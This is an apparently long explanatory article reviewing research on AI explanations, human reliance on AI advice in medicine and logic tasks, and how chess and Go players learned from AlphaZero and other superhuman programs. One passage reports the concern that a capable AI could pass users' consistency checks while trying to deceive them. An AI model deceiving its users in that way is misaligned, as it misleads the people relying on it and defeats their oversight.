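The threshold of one half applies only if all mistakes are equally bad. If missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as ordering an unnecessary biopsy, overriding the system's all-clears does more good than harm as long as the doctor is right more than once in 11 times. She can also order another test when she doubts an answer, which may do much less harm than replacing the answer with her own.

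### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Suppose a system outputs that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself or take the answer on faith. If the system draws the route, she can trace it in seconds, and if it runs through a wall, she knows to look for a route herself. The drawn route can help even if she is worse at mazes than the system, because following a route is much easier than finding one.

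Following the system's route can confirm that an exit is reachable, but a broken route doesn't prove that there is no other. When the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to the exit the system names doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, though the person would still have to trust that no shorter routes existed.

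Fok and Weld's review of 29 experimental results fits the theory. In 21, people who received the AI's advice with an explanation did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three they did, but so did people shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, people given explanations outperformed both, and the explanation let them check the answer, for instance by quoting a passage that contained the answer to a factual question. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were checkable, and the results were already published when they did, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

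On this view, an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful. A route through the maze is just as useful if the system found the answer some other way and drew the route afterwards. Even a faithful explanation doesn't help with the decision unless the person can use it to check the answer.

Explanations can also expose an obvious mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis that depends on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this is rare in practice, because systems often make mistakes for credible reasons. A system may give a bad explanation for a right answer, and a person who rejects the answer because of the explanation will do worse.

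### Recent experiments with language models and clinicians

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which might be easier to use than highlighted words. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The neutral explanations made people follow the model significantly more often, but none of the explanations changed people's accuracy. A further analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

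A better score for appropriate reliance may not mean better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 study, explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the researchers found no evidence that explanations affected people's acceptance of right and wrong advice differently, and they warn against concluding that participants got better at telling the two apart.

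Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a much larger benefit from explanations on one task. They gave 80 people LSAT logic questions along with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that 60% of its answers were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw the model's written explanations scored 72.5%, well above the model's own 60%. They accepted 89% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% without explanations, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5%.

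One likely reason for the gain is that readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. But Fok and Weld had classed written explanations for such questions as uncheckable, so either their classification was too strict or something else explains the gain. Expert-written explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from Bansal and colleagues' study, raised the score only to 55.5%. Each group had just 20 people, so the result needs repeating.

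It also did not carry over to visual puzzles in which people worked out the missing panel of a pattern. In a separate study of 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to about 50%. Adding an explanation left accuracy at 49% but made people more confident.

The success with logic questions also depended on the model being wrong so often. If people responded the same way to a system that was right in 950 of 1,000 cases, they would correct about 24 of its 50 errors but reject about 103 right answers. The combined score would fall from 950 to about 871. People would probably reject fewer answers if they knew how accurate the system was, but explanations that helped them improve on a mediocre model still might not help them improve on this one.

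Nicolson and colleagues tested clinicians with a model that was more accurate than they were. Nine sonographers and a doctor estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with examples from the model's training. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation, compared with 9.4 for the model itself. The further improvement with the explanation was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations.

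These clinicians would have gained most by deferring to the model more. In the final stage, they ignored a better estimate from it about twice as often as they relied on a worse one. They had not been trained to judge age by eye in this way, and some found the model's comparisons did not match their own methods. According to *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, physicians also tend to tolerate an AI's errors less than another physician's, which may lead them to reject a stronger system too readily.

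Other medical findings look more favourable to explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 34 studies that measured effects on clinicians' decisions, and 23 reported better diagnostic performance. Many of these compared clinicians before and after they received AI help, so the improvement may have come from the AI's answers rather than its explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a more direct test, in which researchers varied whether the advice was right. Overall, explanations helped clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice. Explanations can therefore improve how clinicians rely on AI, but these studies don't show that they do so consistently.

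Showing people a model's written chain of thought does not reliably protect them from bad suggestions either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that diagnoses suggested by a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

### Deferring instead of explaining

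These results support an objection to the argument from trust. If a system is right 950 times in 1,000 and a person who sees its explanations is right only 890 times, she would be right more often if she always accepted its answers. Fok and Weld ask whether a superhuman AI should operate alone, and they doubt that a person provides meaningful oversight if explanations only lead her to trust it blindly. Where the law requires a person to decide, an explanation could still improve results by making her defer more often. But the explanation would then work by persuading her, and an equally convincing one from a worse system would do harm.

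The objection is strongest when the score of 950 comes from cases like the present one and mistakes are about equally serious. People can also defer to an AI in some cases and not others. In their study of visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues used answers they had already collected to test a rule that chose the AI's answer when it gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves, and 60% for the AI alone. The rule still needs a fresh test, but the result does suggest that people much weaker than an AI can contribute if something other than their own doubts determines when they decide.

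Explanations can still help a weaker user who knows a relevant fact that the system has got wrong. For example, a system might recommend a drug dose and show that it used a weight of 81 kilograms for a child who weighs 18. A nurse may know far less about drugs than the system does, but she can see this mistake. If ten of the system's 50 errors came from wrong inputs, and she overrode only those and entered the right figures, the number of correct answers could rise from 950 to 960. It would fall below 950 if she also rejected more than ten correct answers because the choice of drug surprised her.

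Users can also ask questions instead of accepting a single explanation. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, suggest questioning an AI the way people question one another, by asking for its reasons, changing an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and pointing out contradictions. Even without enough medical knowledge to judge a system's reasons for a treatment, a patient could notice that two of them were incompatible. These checks can expose some unreliable answers, but a system can be consistently wrong. Chater and Myers acknowledge that a capable system could pass them all and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive its user. Some systems are already more persuasive than experts, so finding a reply convincing gives a user little reason to think it is right.

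## What a model can know that people do not, and how people learn it from behaviour alone

People may want to learn from a superhuman system even if they already know when to rely on it. This is a reason to interpret the system only if it has knowledge that no expert has and people can't acquire that knowledge without an explanation of the system. But the system might win through speed alone, its knowledge might be too hard for people to learn, or people might be able to learn it just by watching the system play.

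### Machine-unique knowledge

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, represents what the machine knows as a set, M, and what humans know as another, H. Their overlap, M∩H, includes the fact that a queen is usually worth more than a rook. H also includes things the machine doesn't know, such as how a particular opponent plays when short of time. Machine-unique knowledge, M−H, is what the machine knows that no human does.

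H includes everything that any human knows, so something new to one person is not in M−H if anyone else already knew it. A beginner might learn from a chess program that rooks belong on open files, but every strong player already knew that. To show that people have acquired machine-unique knowledge, a study has to find people who have learned something that nobody knew before.

A system can become superhuman through raw computing power, through a new way of reasoning with what people already know, or through knowledge that people lack. When the advantage comes from computing power, there may be nothing to teach. A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplying 20-digit numbers, but it uses arithmetic that children learn at school, only faster and more accurately. Similarly, a chess program may find a forced checkmate 15 moves ahead by trying millions of continuations. Players can learn that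 the position is won, but the only reason may be that every defence fails, and they can't repeat the search at the board.

New reasoning is easier to pass on. Every grandmaster knows that a trapped bishop is weak and that losing a pawn is a disadvantage. If a program gives up a pawn to keep the opponent's bishop trapped for 40 moves, and grandmasters would have kept the pawn, they could learn to weigh the two differently. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* sets aside computing power and looks only for new reasoning and new knowledge.

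Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network with search and needs both to play at a superhuman level, so its victories don't show how much of its strength comes from knowledge. It examines far fewer positions than older chess programs did, which suggests that the network's knowledge makes up some of the difference, but it still examines many more than a person could. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* offers more direct evidence from an analysis of the network, which found that AlphaZero's games encode features that human games lack. Some may be useless to people or too hard to learn, so researchers still have to test whether anyone benefits from learning them.

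### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

If what a machine knows hardly overlapped with what people know, people would have no familiar ideas to describe it. AlphaZero is a good test of this overlap because it learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) searched its network for human chess concepts.

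They treated a concept as a rule that gives every position a number. For example, "has both bishops" gives 1 if the player to move still has both bishops, and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose formulas express human ideas such as king safety. The researchers tried to calculate each concept from the network's activations with a linear probe, which multiplies the activations by weights and adds up the results:

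estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Each z is one of the 16,384 activations in a layer, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. The researchers fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero, and typically tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. They kept the probe simple because a more powerful one might have computed king safety from the placement of the pieces, even if the network had not.

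For concepts that vary by degree, they scored each probe as follows:

r² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error ÷ the total squared error from always guessing the average)

An r² of 1 means a probe predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average. By step 64,000 of the network's million training steps, a probe reading its activations after ten layers predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position with an r² above 0.75. Probes for many concepts also did better on the activations than on the raw position, so the network had already partly calculated those concepts.

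Many of the concepts appeared within a short part of training. The network's evaluations began to depend on which side had more pieces at about 16,000 steps, and on king safety, threats and piece mobility from about 32,000. Standard opening moves emerged between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, and the relative values of the pieces settled near those in chess books by 128,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages before he saw the other results. He found that the 16,000-step version misjudged the value of pieces, and that the main advance between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His findings broadly fit the probes' results, although he looked only at how the versions played.

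This is strong evidence that M and H overlap. But a probe can find only concepts that someone has already written down, so it cannot find anything in M−H. A failure is also hard to interpret. Probes for several pawn concepts did badly, but the network may contain those concepts in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Even a successful probe shows only a correlation. A probe for threats to the queen might be detecting something that usually accompanies them, and its success doesn't show that the network uses the concept to choose moves.

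McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest from the real one, to see whether AlphaZero evaluated them differently. In all 12 extreme cases where the estimate favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures in its evaluation, whereas Stockfish can leave them to its search. The differences therefore came from how the two programs work and revealed nothing new about chess.

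An unfamiliar preference may not be a discovery either. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, human players long considered a reply called the Berlin defence slightly worse than the traditional one. Two of four training runs produced networks that gave about 90% of their weight to the Berlin defence, while the networks from the other two favoured the traditional reply almost as heavily. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the replies. Someone who had seen only one of the networks might have mistaken an accident of training for knowledge of which reply was better.

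### Predicting, copying and understanding

Someone who studies a superhuman system may learn to predict what it will do, or to copy its answers in familiar cases, without understanding why they are right. Suppose a Go program recommends leaving a weak group of stones undefended, and a player memorises this. If one of her opponent's stones were a point further left, she wouldn't know whether the advice still held. A player who understood that the group was safe because it could escape towards the centre would check whether the escape route was still open.

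The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks people can gain this sort of understanding from a model without understanding the model itself. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of counters sit on a board, and a counter moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are the other kind. The counters end up in separate areas. It doesn't matter whether someone runs the model on a computer or with coins on a chessboard. At first, the model showed only how fairly mild preferences could produce segregation. It could help explain real cities only once researchers had evidence that such preferences affect where people move.

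Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and argues that it is the main obstacle to understanding, rather than the model's opacity. One of her examples is Deep Patient, a neural network that predicts diseases from medical records. It had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network relied partly on which tests doctors had ordered. Until researchers know whether its patterns reflect the causes of disease, it can't explain why a patient became ill. A network that identifies melanoma in photographs is just as opaque, but doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can add to their understanding.

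Critics reply that the comparison with Schelling's model is weak. Anyone who uses that model knows its rule, even if they don't know how a programmer implemented it, but nobody can state the rule that Deep Patient learned. The objection is serious when researchers want to know why patients fall ill, because they need some idea of which patterns the network uses before they can look for evidence that those patterns reflect causes. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also challenges Sullivan's account, by treating machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without representing what produces them.

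Link uncertainty is unusually low in Go because a Go program evaluates the same game that its users play, and they can test its advice by playing on. If Sullivan is right, professionals should have been able to understand Go better by using programs whose workings they couldn't see.

### How Go professionals improved

Before they had strong programs, Go professionals learned new strategies by studying top players' tournament moves and discussing them with one another, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020). In February 2017 the developer of a program called Leela released a version that was stronger than any professional, and others soon followed. According to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), such a program shows its users three to five suggested moves, the probability of winning after each,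 and the five to ten moves likely to follow. It does not give reasons for its suggestions. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said if his chance of winning fell from 60% to 40% after a move, he knew the move was an error. He thought the programs had made the old discussions almost meaningless.

Choi and colleagues used a later program, Leela Zero, to judge 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in games from 2015 to 2019. Professionals may not consult a program during a game, so a program could help them only through what they had learned beforehand. The researchers looked mainly at the first 30 moves of each game and compared the player's probability of winning after each move with the probability after the program's best move. Before Leela Zero's release, the professionals' moves were worse by 2.47 percentage points on average. Afterwards this gap shrank by 0.756 points,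 or about 30%. The number of moves that lowered a player's chance of winning by ten points or more fell by about a third.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, took a longer view, with 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo as the judge and gave each move a score:

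quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the player's move scores 97. Average move quality changed relatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in their records had contained. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made these novel moves earlier in the game, and the moves were better. Before then, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, the quality of other moves rose by 0.60 points and that of novel moves by about 1.11, so the difference shrank to less than 0.1.

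Both studies measure human play by how closely it approaches a program's standard, so a player who adopted a program's harmless preference might appear to have improved. Game results don't have this problem. Choi and colleagues found that professionals under 27 won 53.1% of their games against older ones before Leela's release and 58.5% afterwards. They expected younger players to use the programs more, and the younger players' moves did improve more. But young players often get better over a few years anyway, and the researchers attribute only about a fifth of the effect on winning to the quality of opening moves.

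Neither study could compare professionals who used the programs with similar professionals who didn't, because nobody recorded who used them and how much. Some indirect evidence suggests that the programs caused the improvement. Players in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was much greater, improved more than those in Japan. And move quality did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the best professionals.

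One aspect of professional play had begun to change earlier, though. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examined games from 1980 to 2026. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network, and linked them by how much their likely control shifted together when a stone was added at random. Their measure of tension (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links) is high when one move can affect many parts of the board. Tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so superhuman programs cannot have started the rise, but they may have accelerated it. It peaked between 2016 and 2019.

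### Whether they copied or understood

If professionals had only memorised the programs' moves, their other moves should not have improved. Shin and colleagues therefore removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still showed a similar rise in quality. This doesn't entirely rule out copying, because a player could have memorised a program's second choice, or Leela Zero's first choice where KataGo preferred something else.

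The researchers found that moves 21 to 50 improved too. By move 21, the sequence of moves in 99% of games is new, so a player can't have memorised the right reply to it. But a new position can still contain a familiar pattern in one corner, and a player may know the program's reply to that pattern.

Professionals' replies also improved when the opponent departed from the program's recommended sequence, where memorised moves are less help. Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the records, dated just before superhuman programs arrived, so that many moves players had copied from a program would no longer count as novel. The increase in novelty hardly changed. Together, these results make it unlikely that memorisation explains all of the improvement. Players seem to have learned something they could apply to new positions, although they may have been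 unable to say what it was.

Other results suggest that this learning was limited. In the study by Choi and colleagues, younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than older ones over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 more over the first 180. If every game had lasted 180 moves, the difference after move 30 would have been only about 0.02 points per move. Players can prepare the opening better than any other part of the game. Cerioli and colleagues found that when neither side is clearly ahead, human error rates still rise steadily through the late middle of the game, whereas programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals now play more complicated positions than they used to, but they don't handle them as well as the programs do.

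Much of the improvement also came from making fewer and smaller mistakes. A colleague could probably have pointed out some of these, in which case the players were learning something in M∩H from the program. The better evidence for M−H is that novel moves became almost as good as other moves, and that even the top tenth of players improved a great deal. Only the programs were stronger than these players. If they learned a kind of opening whose value no one had recognised, that knowledge was in M−H until they learned it.

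### Who benefits

Research on early chess computers shows how people can improve without learning anything new to humanity. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, using the fact that chess computers spread at different times in different places. Western Europeans had access from 1977, but Soviet players only from 1989. Players improved once they had access, but Choi and colleagues point out that only those weaker than the computers benefited. The computers mostly made up for a shortage of human opponents to train with. They were imperfect substitutes because they didn't make typically human mistakes, and so didn't teach players to exploit such mistakes.

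Go programs helped professionals at every level. The lowest-ranked players improved slightly more than the highest-ranked (up to 49% versus up to 45%), and players under 27 improved more than older ones. Everyone in the study was a professional with years of training in reading positions, so the results don't show that an amateur could learn as much from the same list of moves and percentages.

Learning from the same program may also make people play more alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that online chess players with more experience of AI feedback used less diverse openings (a correlation of −0.59). Shin and colleagues studied a different game and measured something else, since players who all choose the same first few moves could still reach a new position by the tenth. But if a whole profession learns from one program, its members may share the program's blind spots, and KataGo's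 weakness in judging a ring of stones shows that a superhuman program can have serious ones.

### What access to a model's internals could add

The Go studies show that people can sometimes learn from a superhuman system without looking inside it. A player can even investigate a program's reasons without access to its activations, which is also a form of interpretability. If she suspects that the program leaves a group undefended because the group has an escape route, she can block the route and see whether the recommendation changes.

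Learning from a model's behaviour alone requires a program that answers any question in seconds and a quick way to test the answers. Go players have both, along with an exact record of every game, and they can return to any position to try another move. Choi and colleagues suggest that radiologists could learn from AI in a similar way, but their evidence comes only from Go. A biologist may be able to question a model just as freely, but if each answer takes months of laboratory work to check, she will get far less practice at telling good advice from bad. Professional Go players improved mainly in the opening, where similar positions often recur, so people may learn less from a model's answers in fields where cases rarely repeat.

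Access to a model's internals could show which examples belong together. A player who reviews 1,000 of a program's surprising moves has to guess which ones share a reason. If researchers could find a concept vector for one of the program's ideas, they could give the player 20 positions in which it was strongly active. They could also find ideas that affect the program's evaluation but rarely change its choice of move, which a player who only watched its moves would probably miss.

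Researchers would have to compare people who learned from the selected positions with equally strong players who spent the same time studying with a normal program to show that this works better than ordinary study. None of these studies of Go and chess made that comparison, because the players had only the programs' moves and evaluations to learn from.

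## Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

Go professionals who studied programs had to guess what surprising moves had in common. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried a more direct way of learning from a superhuman system. They searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas in M−H, the knowledge that a machine has and no human does, and then tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best chess players. They first described the work in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, and published the final version in PNAS in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

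In one example from Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first row and starts moving the pieces to the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to prepare, but Schut and colleagues say it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

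### AlphaZero's network and its search

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of how the game will turn out. Its search, called Monte Carlo tree search, explores what might happen after each move. It repeatedly follows a line (a sequence of moves and replies) from the current position, adds a new position at the end and runs the network on it. At each step, it follows the move with the highest score:

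score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, n is the number of times it has tried this move from there, and c controls how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.55 and a network probability of 0.6. It has tried move B only four times, with an average value of 0.50 and a network probability of 0.1. Move A scores 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.62, and move B scores 0.50 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.70. The search tries B next because it has tried B so few times. When the search ends, AlphaZero normally plays the move it has tried most often.

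AlphaZero's search can override its network's first choice, so studying the network alone might miss the reason for a move. The search also records the line AlphaZero chose and many others that it examined and rejected. Schut and colleagues used this record to look for concepts.

### Finding a direction that separates good lines from bad ones

McGrath and colleagues used probes that needed positions already scored for a known concept. Schut and colleagues wanted to find unknown concepts, so they used AlphaZero's choices between lines of play instead. They assumed that the line AlphaZero chooses often contains more of some concept than the line it rejects.

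They looked for a concept vector v that captures this idea. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations in one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a rejected line. The method solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

As in a linear probe, v·z is a sum of the activations weighted by the numbers in v. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one. The sum on the first line is the L1 norm of v. Minimising it pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it.

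Imagine a layer with only two activations. The chosen line passes through (3, 2) and then (5, 1), and the rejected line through (1, 1) and then (2, 3). A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so this example requires a gap of at least 1 at each step. Subtracting the rejected line from the chosen one gives (2, 1) and (3, −2), so v = (v₁, v₂) must satisfy:

2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

3v₁ − 2v₂ ≥ 1

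The solution with the smallest L1 norm is v = (0.5, 0), which uses only the first activation. It scores the chosen line 1.5 and then 2.5, and the rejected line 0.5 and then 1. Minimising the ordinary length of v instead would give (3/7, 1/7), which uses both activations. The L1 solution is simpler and separates the lines just as well.

A plan can also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. In that case the chosen line should contain less of the concept than the alternative, so the researchers reverse the inequality. If AlphaZero valued two lines almost equally and visited them about as often, its choice between them may have been arbitrary, so the researchers leave that pair out.

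One of the layers Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations. A line of ten moves provides only ten inequalities, which a huge number of vectors would satisfy by coincidence. To narrow the choice, they added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later points, as late as the fifth move for a ten-move line. Before looking for new concepts, they checked that the method could recover ones that people had already labelled.

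The method can only find concepts that correspond to a single direction. Suppose a concept is present when two activations are both 0 or both 1, and absent when they differ. No direction v can represent this concept, because the second number in v would have to be positive for (1, 1) to score higher than (1, 0), but negative for (0, 0) to score higher than (0, 1). Earlier researchers have found many concepts that lie along directions, so the assumption is reasonable, but Schut and colleagues accept that they may have missed others.

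The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* points out that researchers have used similar contrasts between pairs of inputs to find directions in language models, including some that correlate with whether a statement is true. Chess makes this easier in one respect, because AlphaZero's search has already ranked the lines. Someone contrasting good and bad answers from a language model often has to find another way to rank them.

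### Whether AlphaZero's games contain anything extra

Before extracting concepts, the researchers looked for layers likely to contain new ones. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and a set of positions from grandmasters' games through the network, then compared the ranks of the two sets of activations. The rank is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies. For example, the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) have rank 1 because they lie on one line through zero, and adding (1, 0) would raise the rank to 2.

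| Part of the network | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main trunk, AlphaZero's games vary in 412 more directions than human games do. In layer 23, which helps produce the move probabilities, they vary in 227 more. The positions fed into the network were no more varied for AlphaZero's games than for the grandmasters', so the extra variety in these layers must have some other source. Schut and colleagues therefore searched both layers for chess concepts.

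The human games must lack at least 412 of the directions in layer 19, because a 7,857-dimensional space cannot contain an 8,269-dimensional one. But the comparison is between games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play, or avoid a line she knows is good because it is too risky against a human opponent. The difference in rank was a good reason to search these layers, but it is weak evidence that they contain knowledge no human has.

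### Choosing which concepts to teach

The method produces a vector for every set of lines it receives, and many of these vectors represent something players already know or something that applies to only one position. Schut and colleagues used three filters to find the ones worth teaching to grandmasters.

The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, taken from different stages of training, preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points in Elo, the chess rating system, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker one, counting a draw as half a win. If the two disagree about a move, the later version has probably learned something relevant near the end of its training, when it was already extremely strong, so the idea is more likely to be a difficult one.

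The researchers next filtered the concepts by teachability, or whether learning a concept from examples improves the learner on new cases. For each vector, they collected other positions, called prototypes, in which AlphaZero's chosen line satisfied the same inequalities. As a student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that could play chess but did not seem to know the concept. They chose the latest version whose preferred move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

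They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For each training position, they adjusted the student to reduce this quantity, added up over the possible moves:

AlphaZero's probability × ln(AlphaZero's probability ÷ the student's probability)

The total is zero when the student's probability for every move matches AlphaZero's. If AlphaZero gives two moves 80% and 20%, and the student gives them 30% and 70%, the total is about 0.53. After training, the researchers counted how often the student and AlphaZero preferred the same move in prototypes that the student had not seen, so memorising the training positions could not have helped it.

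Another student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, because almost any lesson from a much stronger player might improve a weak one. Suppose students agree with AlphaZero in 3 out of 20 test positions before training, 11 after studying the prototypes and 6 after studying random positions. Only the five extra positions gained from prototypes over random positions would count in favour of the concept. In the examples Schut and colleagues plot, students learned faster from prototypes than from random positions. They learned as much about the concept from fifty passes through a small set of prototypes as from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of AlphaZero's ordinary training.

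Students who had studied the prototypes also improved more on random positions than students who had studied random positions. Some of the improvement on each concept may therefore have come from getting better at chess in general rather than from learning that concept.

Teachability is a useful test because nobody has to say what the concept is, or even recognise it. A vector that stands for nothing useful should not help a student with new positions. But the student here is an earlier version of the teacher, with the same kind of network and some of the same training. It may easily learn something from 50 passes through the data that a person could not learn at all. The test can filter out useless concepts, and it removed 97.6% of the candidates, but only testing with people can show whether people can learn the rest.

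The last filter was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from directions found in human games, and then from the same number of directions found in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

Each error is the squared length of the part of the vector that the directions cannot reproduce. For example, if human games provide only the direction (1, 0) and AlphaZero's games only (0, 1), the human direction can reproduce the 0.6 in the vector (0.6, 0.8) but not the 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.64. AlphaZero's direction leaves an error of 0.36, so the novelty score is the difference, 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would have passed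 the teachability filter and about 17 would have passed both.

The novelty filter looks lenient. The vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games would probably reproduce them better than directions from human games, even if every grandmaster knew the idea. Like the comparison of ranks, the filter also measures what people have played, not what they know. The researchers used it instead of asking experts whether an idea was new, because almost any chess idea resembles an older one when put into words.

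### The grandmasters' scores

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All had held a world title of some kind, and Kramnik had worked on the earlier study of AlphaZero's network. The researchers wanted players this strong because someone at the limits of human knowledge should find it easiest to learn an idea just beyond those limits. They took this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who wrote about the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help.

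Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, writing down their moves and thoughts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines. In the third, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, and never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a player who found AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason received no credit. This rule guards against lucky guesses, but it requires someone to judge the players' reasons.

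| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 or 16 (47% or 44%) |

Each puzzle is worth six to eight percentage points, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle, whether the final score was out of 15 or 16. The preprint gives that score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16, while the PNAS version prints 7 out of 15 beside an improvement of 6%, which fits only 16.

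Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 or 52 afterwards. They improved on eight of 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

These scores are unlikely to be due to luck alone. If studying had made no difference, each player would have been as likely to do worse as to do better, and the chance of all four improving would have been less than 1 in 16. The first grandmaster's result is the most striking. If that player had been able to solve the same five puzzles all along, the chance that all five would have been in the third phase is about 2%.

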